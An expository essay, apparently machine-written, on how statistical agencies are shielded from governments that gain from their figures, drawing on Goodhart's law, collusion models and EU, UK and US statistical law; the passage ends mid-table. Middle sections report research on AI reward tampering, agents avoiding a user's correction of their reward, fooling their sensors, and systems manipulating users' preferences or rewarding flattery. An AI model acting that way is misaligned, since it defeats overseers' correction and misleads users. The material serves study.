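# Independence of Statistical Agencies and the Separation of Measurer from Optimizer

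## What it means to separate the measurer from the optimizer

Official statistics are the figures a state publishes about its economy and population, such as inflation, employment and government borrowing. In most countries a national statistical office, itself part of the state, produces them, and voters, lenders and treaty partners use them to judge the government. Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, a study of how governments tamper with economic data, start from the conflict of interest this creates. A government wants to report low inflation and a small deficit, and only the administration it controls holds the data needed to calculate them. Statistical laws and professional codes are meant to separate those who want a good figure from those who calculate it.

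The optimizer is whoever acts to improve a score and gains when it improves. Examples include a finance ministry trying to reduce the deficit and a company whose product has to pass a test. An AI system in training is also an optimizer, since the training procedure keeps adjusting the system until its score improves. The measurer is whoever defines, collects, computes and publishes the score. A firewall is the set of rules that keeps the optimizer from influencing the measurer.

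The score is usually an indicator. In the strict sense given in *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, an indicator is a set of statistics that serves as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly. A consumer price index, for example, tracks the cost of a set basket of household goods and services as a proxy for the cost of living. A deficit ratio is a government's spending minus its revenue in a year, divided by gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in that year), and it is a proxy for the soundness of the public finances. Neither measure is the same as what it stands for. A government can, for example, take on a large future expense that does not appear in this year's deficit.

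Professional independence is the measurer's authority to decide on methods, content and timing of publication without outside instruction. In European Union law, *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) defines it to cover the choice of techniques, definitions, methodologies and sources, and the timing and content of every release, "free from any pressures from political or interest groups" or from public authorities. The 2009 text made an exception for budgets and for "definitions of statistical needs", which roughly means that politicians could still decide what was worth counting. The amended wording of 2015, given on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Professional independence* page, no longer has that exception. Both versions list only decisions that the statistician makes, so they don't cover what a ministry does with its own money before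 the statistician counts it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The standard account of what goes wrong when rewards depend on a number comes from monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), first presented at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, reviewed the UK's troubled experience with a new approach to monetary policy from 1971 onwards. The Reserve Bank lists the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

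The regularity in question linked the quantity of money to incomes, and so to inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, describes how central banks in the early 1970s wanted something they could steer in order to control inflation. Each tended to pick whichever measure of the money supply had until then moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some of that was to be expected after an oil shock and a property boom and bust, but the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the measures that the central banks had chosen as targets. The account calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a theorem. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases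 to be a good measure."

In this founding case, the targets would have failed even if a perfectly independent measurer had published correct money-supply figures throughout, because the problem was the link between money and incomes. The blog also describes a second mechanism that is much closer to the concerns of a statistical office. Authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and to claim success they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate.

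Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law in the 1970s, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably has precedence. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". These are separate harms. Suppose a city judges its police by the share of reported crimes they solve. Officers can raise the share by not recording complaints that look hopeless, which makes the indicator misleading. They can also drop hard investigations and pursue easy ones, which makes the policing worse even though the published share may be perfectly accurate.

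How much of this could a firewall prevent? Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it, and they sort such effects by mechanism. The simplest needs no dishonesty at all. Write the measured score M as the true goal G plus random error:

M = G + error

Anyone who selects the cases with the highest proxy scores selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky errors, so the winners are predictably worse than their scores suggest, no matter who does the measuring. A proxy can also fail at extreme values, where the relationship learned under ordinary conditions no longer holds. Or someone can change the proxy without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades. Agents with goals of their own can exploit the proxy in any of these ways. Separating the measurer from the optimizer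 stops people from altering the grades, but it does little about the other problems, except insofar as an independent measurer is free to notice that the proxy no longer tracks the goal and to replace it.

### Four ways to get a better figure

A common definition of political interference in statistics is the attempt to gain partisan or regional advantage by shaping a statistical product against the judgment of a nonpartisan agency. Aragão and Linsi take this definition from Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the US Census Bureau. They studied Greece's deficit figures, Argentina's inflation index and Brazil's public accounts, and found that interference rarely matched the popular picture of a minister who knows the true number and orders the office to publish another. They distinguish four types of manipulation.

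Outright manipulation, the kind of interference most people imagine, means publishing a figure that the experts know is wrong and that no legitimate method would produce. Only an extraordinarily strong executive can do this, and the risk of scandal is high.

Statisticians can choose a convenient guess when nobody knows the true figure. Aragão and Linsi point to Morten Jerven's fieldwork in West African statistical offices, where governments often did not know the size of their own population or national income. A statistician there who slightly raises an estimate under pressure may not feel he is lying, because he had no firm number to depart from.

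Using methodology space means choosing, among defensible methods, the one that gives the favourable figure. The choice can be wide because international manuals deliberately leave options open to suit countries with different economies and records. One pair of researchers found that Denmark's liabilities to foreign owners of its unlisted companies ranged from 22 to 156 percent of GDP, depending on which accepted method they applied. Aragão and Linsi concede that this example is extreme.

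A government can also influence a figure indirectly, by changing what the statistician counts while leaving the method and the data alone. A correct calculation then gives a favourable figure without any real improvement. Shortly before France joined the European monetary union, its government took over the future pension liabilities of the part-privatized France Télécom in exchange for a single payment of 37.5 billion francs. The payment counted as revenue at once and the pensions fell due later, which helped bring the deficit just under the treaty limit of three percent of GDP.

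The conditions under which Aragão and Linsi expect each type are these:

| Type of manipulation | Do experts broadly agree on the true figure? | What politicians try to change | Agency's statistical capacity | Agency's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright manipulation | Yes | The headline figure | Irrelevant | Very low |
| Convenient guessing | No | The headline figure | Low | Low |
| Use of methodology space | Yes | The choice of method | Relatively high | Relatively low |
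| Indirect means | Yes | The activity that the statistic counts | High | High |

The bottom row matters most for anyone who hopes independence will fix the problem. Where the agency is capable and free from pressure, manipulation moves to indirect means. The other types require a statistician to give in, but a government can rearrange its own payments without asking one. Indirect manipulation doesn't even fit Prewitt's definition well, because nobody overrules the agency's judgment about how to count.

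This entry in the table is more a well-argued expectation than a measured result. Aragão and Linsi chose three governments that had been caught manipulating their statistics, and they say such cases cannot show how common manipulation is. They also argue that indirect methods usually give a government less room to distort the figures than blunter ones do, so a firewall that forces it to use indirect methods probably reduces the possible distortion.

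### Brazil's delayed payments

Brazil under President Dilma Rousseff illustrates the mechanism. In the early 2010s the economy was slowing and the government wanted to spend more, but it also wanted its finances to look healthy before the 2014 election.

In one attempt, Brazil's finance minister, Guido Mantega, wrote to the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asking for a change in how it calculated the country's public debt. The IMF and the Brazilian central bank used different methods, mainly because they treated government bonds held by the central bank differently. For 2012, the central bank's method put the debt at 58.7 percent of GDP, and the IMF's put it at 68 percent. Aragão and Linsi think Mantega's argument had merit. The IMF discussed the point in a report but kept publishing debt figures by its own method, and most investors kept using them. At least on the choice of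 method, the IMF series worked as a parallel measure, meaning a second measurement of the same thing by someone the optimizer does not control.

The other attempt needed no outside consent. State-owned banks paid out unemployment benefits, the family allowance Bolsa Família and various subsidies on the government's behalf. The treasury was supposed to reimburse them without much delay, but no formal rule set a deadline. The arrears had been growing slowly since 2008, and between 2012 and 2014 the treasury let them pile up. Beneficiaries still got their money, but until the treasury reimbursed the banks, the spending appeared in no headline fiscal indicator. The debt statistics left out what the government owed the banks because technically the banks were providing a service, and the deficit statistics left it out because Brazil recorded spending on a cash basis, when the treasury paid.

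This worked without any statistician falsifying anything. The delayed payments appeared in more detailed published accounts, but omitting them from the headline figures was enough to keep them out of public discussion for a while.

The sums were modest. Nelson Barbosa, who served as finance minister under Rousseff, told Aragão and Linsi in an interview that the arrears peaked at less than 0.8 percent of GDP. He had some reason to make the affair look small, though his figure fits the general expectation that indirect means give a government only a little room. Lawyers disagreed about whether the delays were legal, since earlier governments had also paid late, if only for short periods. The Federal Court of Auditors sided with the critics and rejected the government's accounts for 2014. That opened the way to charges of fiscal irresponsibility and, in August 2016, to Rousseff's removal from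 office. Auditors with authority over the conduct itself dealt with the problem, rather than a better-insulated statistical office.

### Moral indicators and their two objects

Inflation and deficits are comparatively easy cases because there is at least a manual for measuring them. A moral indicator measures how morally good something is, and that something can be either of two quite different objects.

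Governments are also optimizers when the thing being measured is the moral state of a society, and the four types of manipulation carry over fairly well. Attitude surveys record what treatment of others people find acceptable. Counts of practices cover, for example, how many executions a state carries out or how many people work under force. Rights indices use expert judgments about matters such as torture or free speech to score each country. A state that wanted fewer executions on its record could hide some, or it could let its police shoot suspects before trial, which would lower even an honest count. Counts of forced labour can mislead in the opposite direction, because the practice is hidden and a country that sends out more inspectors will tend to record more of it.

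The other object is the moral conduct of an AI system, measured by its score on a test of ethical judgment, how often it deceives people in set tasks, and how often it helps with a harmful request. The optimizers are the developer, who wants to sell the system, and the system itself during training.

Good results for an AI system are weak evidence about the society that uses it, and vice versa. The system could behave perfectly on every test while the society grew more callous for unrelated reasons. But if a widely used AI system gained from better results on a survey of public attitudes, it would become an optimizer of that social indicator too, and changing what people tell interviewers may be much easier than changing how they treat each other.

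Without such numbers, people mostly have to take the developer's word. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system, or a hospital deciding whether to buy it, needs some evidence about its conduct, and a public that has lived with AI for ten years may reasonably ask whether people are treating each other any better. But the evidence is useful only as long as the score has not itself become the goal. If a developer trains a system against a deception test until the rate reaches zero, the system may no longer deceive, or it may deceive only in ways the test misses. The published rate is zero either way, so the test can no longer distinguish the two cases. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as more power is directed at the proxy, and that this makes them especially critical for AI.

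"Keeping the indicator from the optimizer" can therefore mean that the optimizer has no control over the measurer, that it never sees the test, or that nobody trains it on the score. A statistical office's professional independence provides only the first. A finance ministry knows how the office computes the deficit, and voters reward it for a small one. The other two probably matter more for an AI system, which can adapt to a known test far more easily than a government can rearrange its accounts. Even all three together would leave a motive to score well. Once a regulator licenses systems by their scores, the developer gains from a high score whether or not it has seen the test. Removing that motive would mean basing no decisions on the score, which would then hardly be worth collecting.

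Experts can broadly agree, within limits, on what a deficit is, but people disagree about what counts as harm, or how much an execution should weigh against a censored newspaper. That disagreement gives whoever builds a moral index a great deal of room to choose the methodology, and independence from the optimizer does not determine how they will use that room. Aragão and Linsi note that academics, think tanks and international organizations, like governments, can bias figures, and these are the bodies most likely to end up measuring morality.

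## What theory predicts when the judged party can influence the measure

Anyone judged by a figure has a reason to raise it in whichever way is easiest. A small invented model shows how much a firewall can help. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real government or AI system.

### A worked illustration

Suppose an actor gains one unit of benefit for every point it adds to a published figure. It can add points by making real improvements, by indirect means such as rearranging what gets counted, or by manipulating the figure outright. Only real improvements change what the figure is meant to measure. A firewall between the actor and the measurer prevents outright manipulation but not the indirect means.

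In Case A, the actor has a fixed budget of 10 units of effort. Each unit adds 1 point to the reading if spent on real improvement, 2 if spent on indirect means and 5 if spent on manipulation. The actor therefore puts all 10 units into manipulation, and the reading rises by 50 with no real improvement. Once a firewall blocks manipulation, the actor moves all 10 units to indirect means, and the reading rises by 20, still with no real improvement.

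Case B has no fixed budget, but each additional point from a route costs more than the last. Supplying x points by a route costs c·x²/2, where c is 1 for real improvement, 0.5 for indirect means and 0.2 for manipulation. The actor adds points until the cost of another, about c·x, equals the 1 it earns, so x = 1/c. It supplies 1 point by real improvement, 2 by indirect means and 5 by manipulation, for a total of 8. Closing off manipulation lowers the total to 3 but leaves real improvement at 1 point.

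| | Rise in reading, no firewall | Real part | Rise in reading, with firewall | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Case B | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In this model, the firewall always reduces the false part of the reading if the actor was manipulating at all. The false part falls from 50 points to 20 in Case A and from 7 to 2 in Case B. But the firewall may not produce any real improvement. That depends on which remaining route raises the reading most per unit of effort, and on whether the routes compete for the same effort. If indirect means had yielded only half a point per unit in Case A, the same firewall would have moved all 10 units into real improvement. In Case B the routes don't compete, so closing one doesn't change the effort put into the others.

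The firewall may still help indirectly by making strong rewards safer to use. Suppose the actor in Case B gains 2 per point instead of 1, and so supplies twice as much by every route. It then produces 2 real points, along with 14 false ones if there is no firewall or 4 if there is. The result with the firewall is better on both counts than the original 1 real point and 7 false ones.

### When a higher reading means a worse result

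The false points in this model are useless but do no harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) asked when pushing up a measure starts to harm the goal. They use the same equation as Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the measure M is the true goal G plus a gap. The gap is random and, in most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, independent of G. They treat optimizing as keeping only the cases with the highest M, such as the top 1 percent of job candidates, and then examine how good those cases are on G.

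They prove that the answer depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, which describes how quickly gaps become rarer as they get larger. This happens extremely fast under a normal distribution (the bell curve), but very large gaps remain fairly common under a power law.

When the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, selecting on M keeps working even as selection becomes strict. The correlation between M and G among the selected cases falls toward zero, but very slowly. With an exponential gap, which has a somewhat thicker tail, and a goal that lies between 0 and 1, selection raises the average G up to a point, after which M keeps rising and the average G stays flat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless. In the strong form, over-optimizing is harmful. This happens with a power-law gap and the same bounded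 goal. The average G first rises and then drops sharply, back toward what random picking would give, and among the top cases a higher M goes with a lower G.

When a selector keeps only high readings, the worse cases it keeps can have a higher average reading than the better ones. Suppose it keeps readings of 5 or more. A case with G = 1 then needs a gap of at least 4, and a case with G = 0 needs a gap of at least 5. Under a power law, the average gap above a threshold exceeds the threshold by a fixed proportion, say half. The selected cases with G = 1 therefore have an average gap of 6 and an average reading of 7, while those with G = 0 have an average gap and reading of 7.5. This result depends on whether the gap or the goal has the thicker tail. If the goal does, the highest readings come mostly from outstanding cases, and M remains an excellent guide.

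El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to derive a rough limit on selectivity when the gap between measure and goal has a thick tail. If the two have an overall correlation of 0.9, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 49 percent. At 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the gap is normally distributed, their rough threshold at a correlation of 0.99 is about one case in 50 billion. So one can infer rather little from a high correlation between an indicator and what it stands for about how far anyone can safely optimize the indicator.

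In a constructed worst case, the true goal G falls without limit as the measure M rises, because the gap between them has a tail that is thickest where G is lowest. The gap still averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, so checking the measure's average error and spread would not reveal the problem.

These theorems treat the gap as random error, with nobody cheating, but they suggest another reason to want a firewall. Aragão and Linsi expect indirect manipulation to leave less room for distortion than dictating the headline figure. If they are right, a firewall removes the largest gaps, which do the most damage when people choose between governments or policies by their figures.

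The assumption that gap and goal are independent is hard to accept for official statistics, because a government has most reason to shade a figure when the truth is bad. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption and consider two cases. In one, goal and gap are both normal and the goal varies more than the gap. The correlation among the top cases still goes to zero, but the average G keeps rising with M, which they call benign. A gap that tends to be larger when the goal is low helps here, because good cases then have smaller gaps and must be even better to reach a given reading.

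In the other case, the gap has a thick tail and tends to be largest when the goal is near zero. Pushing M up then drives G down to zero, its lowest possible value. A thinner tail makes G fall faster in this example, contrary to the general message of the 2024 results. How the gap depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how thick its tail is.

The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. For Majka and El-Mhamdi, "weak" means that the average goal stays below its maximum, and "strong" means that it falls to its minimum. The power-law case above, where the average G drops back to the level of random picking, is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one. Neither paper establishes how common thick-tailed gaps are in real indicators, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list this among the things researchers should measure next.

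### Bribing or threatening the measurer

The firewall in the worked model holds by assumption, but the actor in Case B would gain from breaking it. Manipulation brings in 5 points and takes effort worth 2.5, so before starting, the actor would pay the measurer up to 2.5 to ignore it. If the measurer finds the false points afterwards, the actor would pay up to 5 to suppress the finding, because the effort has already been spent.

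The French economist Jean Tirole studied this kind of deal in a three-tier model, usually cited from its 1986 version. The earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes a principal who wants some work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the agent's work than the principal can. One of its examples is a firm that hires an auditor to examine a company it is taking over. For official statistics, the principal would be the voters, the supervisor would be the statistical office, and the agent would be the government.

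Without secret deals, the principal's problem is easy. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are bad. If the principal pays the engineer a fixed wage, the engineer gains nothing by lying. The principal can then cut the worker's pay for each faulty part reported, which gives the worker a reason to be careful.

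If the worker and the engineer can make side payments that the principal cannot see, they can split the money the worker saves on every faulty part the engineer leaves out of the report. A fixed wage no longer keeps the engineer honest, because it pays nothing extra for an honest report and even a small bribe is worth taking. Linking the engineer's pay to the report doesn't help in this example either, because the two can agree in advance to send whichever report earns them the most in total and share the money. Tirole concludes that the principal, who could learn everything at little cost without side payments, now can't learn anything at any price and might as well not hire a supervisor.

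He calls the example extreme. If the principal can also see an outcome that depends on the true quality of the parts, the engineer's pay can depend on that outcome, and supervision becomes useful again. A parallel measure could serve the same purpose for a statistical office.

Tirole expected most side payments to take some form other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's 1963 study of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly as evidence that such coalitions exist. At the monopoly, foremen mostly sided with their workers, and it was very hard to learn from them what went on in their shops. Instead of offering a bribe, an agent can threaten to take away something the supervisor values. This can require less of the agent, who never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. A government that appoints the chief statistician and sets the office's budget is much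 better placed to make threats than Tirole's worker, who does not employ the engineer.

Suppose the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. The principal can then keep the supervisor honest by offering a bonus for damaging evidence, as long as the bonus exceeds what a bribe would be worth to the supervisor. In Case B, once the false points are in place, the bonus has to be just over 5. If bribes are risky or awkward, so that the supervisor values each unit received at only 0.6, a bonus just over 3 is enough. The principal would seldom have to pay it, because an actor who expects exposure has no reason to manipulate.

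The principal has to pay more for evidence about something the agent did not choose. In later versions of the model, the supervisor learns how productive the agent is. An agent who finds the job easy would like the principal to think it is hard, because the principal will then pay more for the same work. No bonus can deter an agent from being productive, so the evidence keeps appearing and the principal has to pay for it each time.

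The principal can also reduce the agent's stake in the report, which makes bribes smaller but gives the agent less reason to work. Tirole therefore expects organizations to use weaker incentives than they otherwise would and to rely on impersonal rules. He also argues that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, which he uses to explain why some states have independent corps of civil servants who move from post to post. Bonuses look unsuitable for statistics, because an office paid more whenever it reported high inflation would be hardly more credible than one penalized for doing so.

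That objection matters most when nobody can verify what the supervisor reports. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, extend the model to this "soft" information. A supervisor indifferent to risk could take over the hierarchy's whole profit or loss, and would then have every reason to supervise well. It is hard to see what this would mean for a statistical office. For a supervisor who dislikes risk, the best contract has to balance incentives for honesty against insurance. They show that this contract matches the one from a simpler model with verifiable evidence, in which side deals waste part of the money. The size of that waste is an assumption in the simpler model, but here it depends on the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and how much the supervisor dislikes risk.

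*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) also considers deals struck in advance, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. It finds that the principal can ignore such deals when monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. Testing whether any of this theory describes real auditors requires field evidence, such as an audit experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

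### Reward tampering in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems, a program called the agent learns to choose actions that maximize its total reward. Another program, the reward function, calculates the reward from data about what has happened. The agent is the optimizer and the reward function is the measurer. Unlike a finance ministry, the agent may be able to access the measuring apparatus directly.

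*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for example by rewriting its code or interfering with the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the input, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. The definition excludes most of what researchers call gaming, where the reward process works as built but the agent finds an unintended way to score well. Gaming is the closest equivalent of indirect means.

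Their main example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants each diamond to count +1 and each rock −1. The reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. Two squares in the grid switch the weights for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. An agent that simply maximizes its reward sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.

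One remedy is to make the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent then gains nothing, by that standard, from changing the function. Similarly, a minister would have no reason to change the price-index method for next year if voters always judged the minister's record by today's method.

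But if the agent takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, so the original mistake becomes permanent. A variant of the agent plans as though it will always keep its current reward function, although it won't. This variant has no reason to avoid the user or change the weights, and it eventually gathers diamonds as intended.

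Other designs treat the user's feedback as evidence about a goal, and the agent cannot alter that goal. If such an agent knows it can trust the user, it consults the user as early as possible to learn the goal. Everitt and colleagues note that a desire for information can also cause problems, for instance if an agent forcefully interrogates the user.

None of these designs deals with false input. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on the diamonds the agent can see, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One solution is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, because an agent that needs to predict what it will see next has reason to track where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

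A developer could also build a firewall by isolating or encrypting the reward process. Everitt and colleagues do not expect that to keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to remove the incentive to tamper. Their results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and they leave open how to specify a good reward. In the terms of the worked model, their approach makes manipulation worthless to the actor, but indirect means remain available.

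### Changing the people who judge

Sometimes the measure is a person's own judgement, as when a company trains a recommendation system on what users click or a chatbot on how people rate its answers. The system can then raise its score by changing the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. In the usual model, a fixed reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. In the paper's model, the reward function R_θ also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. People in different states of mind may value the same action differently, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

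In their example, Bob would rather not see conspiracy theories, but showing him one turns him into a believer who wants more. He scores the first at −100, because he judges it with his original preferences, and every later one at +100. After three steps the total is +100. A system that maximizes the total of these scores will therefore always influence Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Bob gives an honest answer every time, and nobody alters the record. A firewall around his answers would change nothing.

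El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar situation, in which a user's stated preference drifts toward whatever an algorithm has already recommended. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and tested each on a simulated user who drifted less than the real one would. Test scores correlated with real results at 0.8, but the algorithm with the best test score, 61,099, scored only 986 with the real user. The best available algorithm would have scored 56,539. They do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that a test can correlate well with real results and still select an algorithm that performs very badly.

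Carroll and colleagues show that making a system plan less far ahead helps with only some kinds of influence. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and leaves less time for influence to raise the system's score. But it also makes the system ignore long-term harm, so a system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait that eventually destroys the user's trust. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if the changed person would on average give higher scores than the unchanged person ever would.

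It is harder to decide which version of the person should do the judging. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, even ones the person would have outgrown |
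| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and some harmful influence remains |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy |
| The person now, with no regard for the future | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
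| Every possible version, none of them worse off than without the system | May leave inaction as the only acceptable policy |

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer. Carroll and colleagues think this comes close to judging the answer by the preferences people end up with, which the answer may have changed. Training can then reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information if these lead to higher ratings.

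Judging outcomes by the person's initial preferences resembles the remedy for reward tampering in which the agent keeps using its current reward function. Carroll and colleagues credit a version of it to Everitt and co-authors. It removes the direct incentive to change the person. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he drifts away. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

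The mathematics alone is not enough to tell which influence is bad. Bob's numbers could just as well describe a child who hates piano practice and later loves it, and most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whether earlier or later preferences should count.

The same choice arises for an index of a society's moral attitudes. If it records what people approve of now, anyone who can change their views can raise it. If it scores everyone against the views of a base year, persuasion can't raise it, but every later change of mind counts as a decline, including real moral progress. Comparing people's views with what they would have thought without the influence largely avoids both problems. Carroll and colleagues can assume such a baseline in their model, but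 it would be very hard to observe for an AI system that most of a population already uses.

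## What statistical laws and professional codes protect

Most rules protecting official statisticians from their governments date from the last thirty-five years, and legislators often added them after something went wrong. The order in which these rules appeared gives some idea of which kinds of interference people worried about.

### From methods to the head of the office

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) have the widest reach. The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* traces them to a conference of European statisticians in 1991. The UN Statistical Commission, where national chief statisticians meet, adopted them in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014.

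Under the ten principles, statistical agencies choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations", explain how they arrived at their figures, and may comment publicly when someone misuses them. The principles do not cover who appoints or dismisses an agency's head, who sets its budget, or when it publishes its figures. The General Assembly calls professional independence crucial, but its resolutions do not bind states, and it leaves each country to guarantee that independence by law.

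In *Ensuring the Professional Independence of European Statistics*, O'Hanlon (2026), a former head of Ireland's Central Statistics Office, recounts the history of the European rules. Until 1997, national offices mostly supplied figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, under "gentlemen's agreements". A 1992 study found that only half the countries had any legal provision for independence. The first European statistical law, in 1997, treated independence as one part of impartiality and was mainly concerned with the choice of techniques, definitions and methods.

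In the early 2000s, doubts about some countries' economic data drew attention to how figures are produced and released. The European Statistics Code of Practice, published in 2005, made professional independence its first principle and extended it to the release of statistics. Indicator 1.4 gives the head of the agency "sole responsibility" for methods, standards and procedures, and for the content and timing of releases. Other indicators require agencies to publish figures separately from political statements and require their heads to be senior enough to deal with ministers. A 2011 revision added an eighth indicator, on how governments appoint and dismiss the head.

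Indicator 1.4 matters most because it names one person, the head of the statistical authority. A minister who wants a different figure has to persuade, replace or get around that person, and packing a committee would not work. But the head also bears the consequences alone. In the prosecution of Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greece's statistical authority, Greek courts read the indicator in a way that O'Hanlon considers incorrect.

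In *Don't blame the herald* (2025), Mann, who directs statistics at the European Central Bank, names that prosecution as one reason for the 2015 change in EU law. The European Union's *Amending Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European Statistics* (2015) turned much of the code into binding law. Heads of national offices decide on methods and releases, and may "neither seek nor take instructions" from any government. They run their offices and may comment publicly on their offices' budgets. Governments must recruit them on professional criteria alone and may not dismiss them for reasons that compromise professional independence.

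The amendment also gave statistical offices free access to administrative records, the files that ministries and other public bodies keep for their own purposes, such as collecting tax or paying benefits. An office must have a say when another body designs or discontinues such records. These rules protect the office from a ministry that withholds data without interfering with its methods. Mann writes that after the Greek deficit revision of 2009, the EU had already given Eurostat access to government accounts and the right to inspect them on site.

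Some protections are weaker than they look. The 2015 amendment mentions release calendars, equal access for all users and adequate funding only in its preamble, which explains the law's aims but creates no duties. And although the amendment removed the exception for "definitions of statistical needs", the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, still adopt the programme that determines which European statistics exist. Elected politicians therefore keep most of the say over what to count, even though a chief statistician has sole responsibility for the methods.

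The latest change came in 2024 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024). Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2026) describes it as the second amendment since 2009 and lists new rules on privately held data among its main changes. Statistical offices can require companies to hand over data they need. The European Commission can fine a company up to €25,000 for ignoring its demand, and up to €50,000 for a repeat within three years. The regulation also calls for governments to justify and explain any early termination of an agency head's contract, but that wording is again in the preamble, and the article on agency heads did not change.

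### Three national arrangements

The United Kingdom removed its statistical office from ministers' control through the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. The Act created a board, known as the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) is the Authority's executive office. The Authority writes a code of practice and assesses official statistics against it.

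But ministers kept two powers. They still make the rules on who may see official figures before publication, although the ONS ended early access to its own figures in 2017. The Act also gave the finance minister a veto over certain changes to the retail prices index, an inflation measure that determines what the government pays on some of its bonds. The veto applies if the Bank of England judges that a change is fundamental and would materially harm the holders of those bonds. It protects investors from a government that might want to pay them less, but it also lets a politician block a change in statistical method.

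In the United States, the main statistical agencies are inside the departments whose policies their figures help to judge. A 2024 regulation from the White House budget office, often called the Trust Regulation, requires these departments to let their statistical agencies work objectively and without interference. A 1985 directive on the main economic indicators requires agencies to publish a release schedule, lets the President see figures shortly before release, and requires other officials to wait an hour afterward before commenting. A 2008 directive covers the timing of other statistical releases. These rules govern the agencies' work but don't remove the President's power to dismiss their heads, and the budget office that wrote them works for the President.

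Argentina's statistical institute, INDEC, has much less protection. It operates under a 1968 law and belongs to the economy ministry, so the minister whose record depends on its inflation index also has authority over the institute. A 2026 proposal would give INDEC legal protection.

### What each protection closes

Set against the four types of manipulation, the protections in these texts look like this:

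| Protection | Manipulation it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment on professional criteria | Outright manipulation by a loyal appointee | The government can still choose the most accommodating of several qualified candidates |
| Limits on dismissal | Outright manipulation and convenient guessing under threat | A government may dismiss without giving a reason, or make the job impossible |
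| Budget run by the head of the office | Pressure to guess conveniently in return for money | The government still decides how much money there is |
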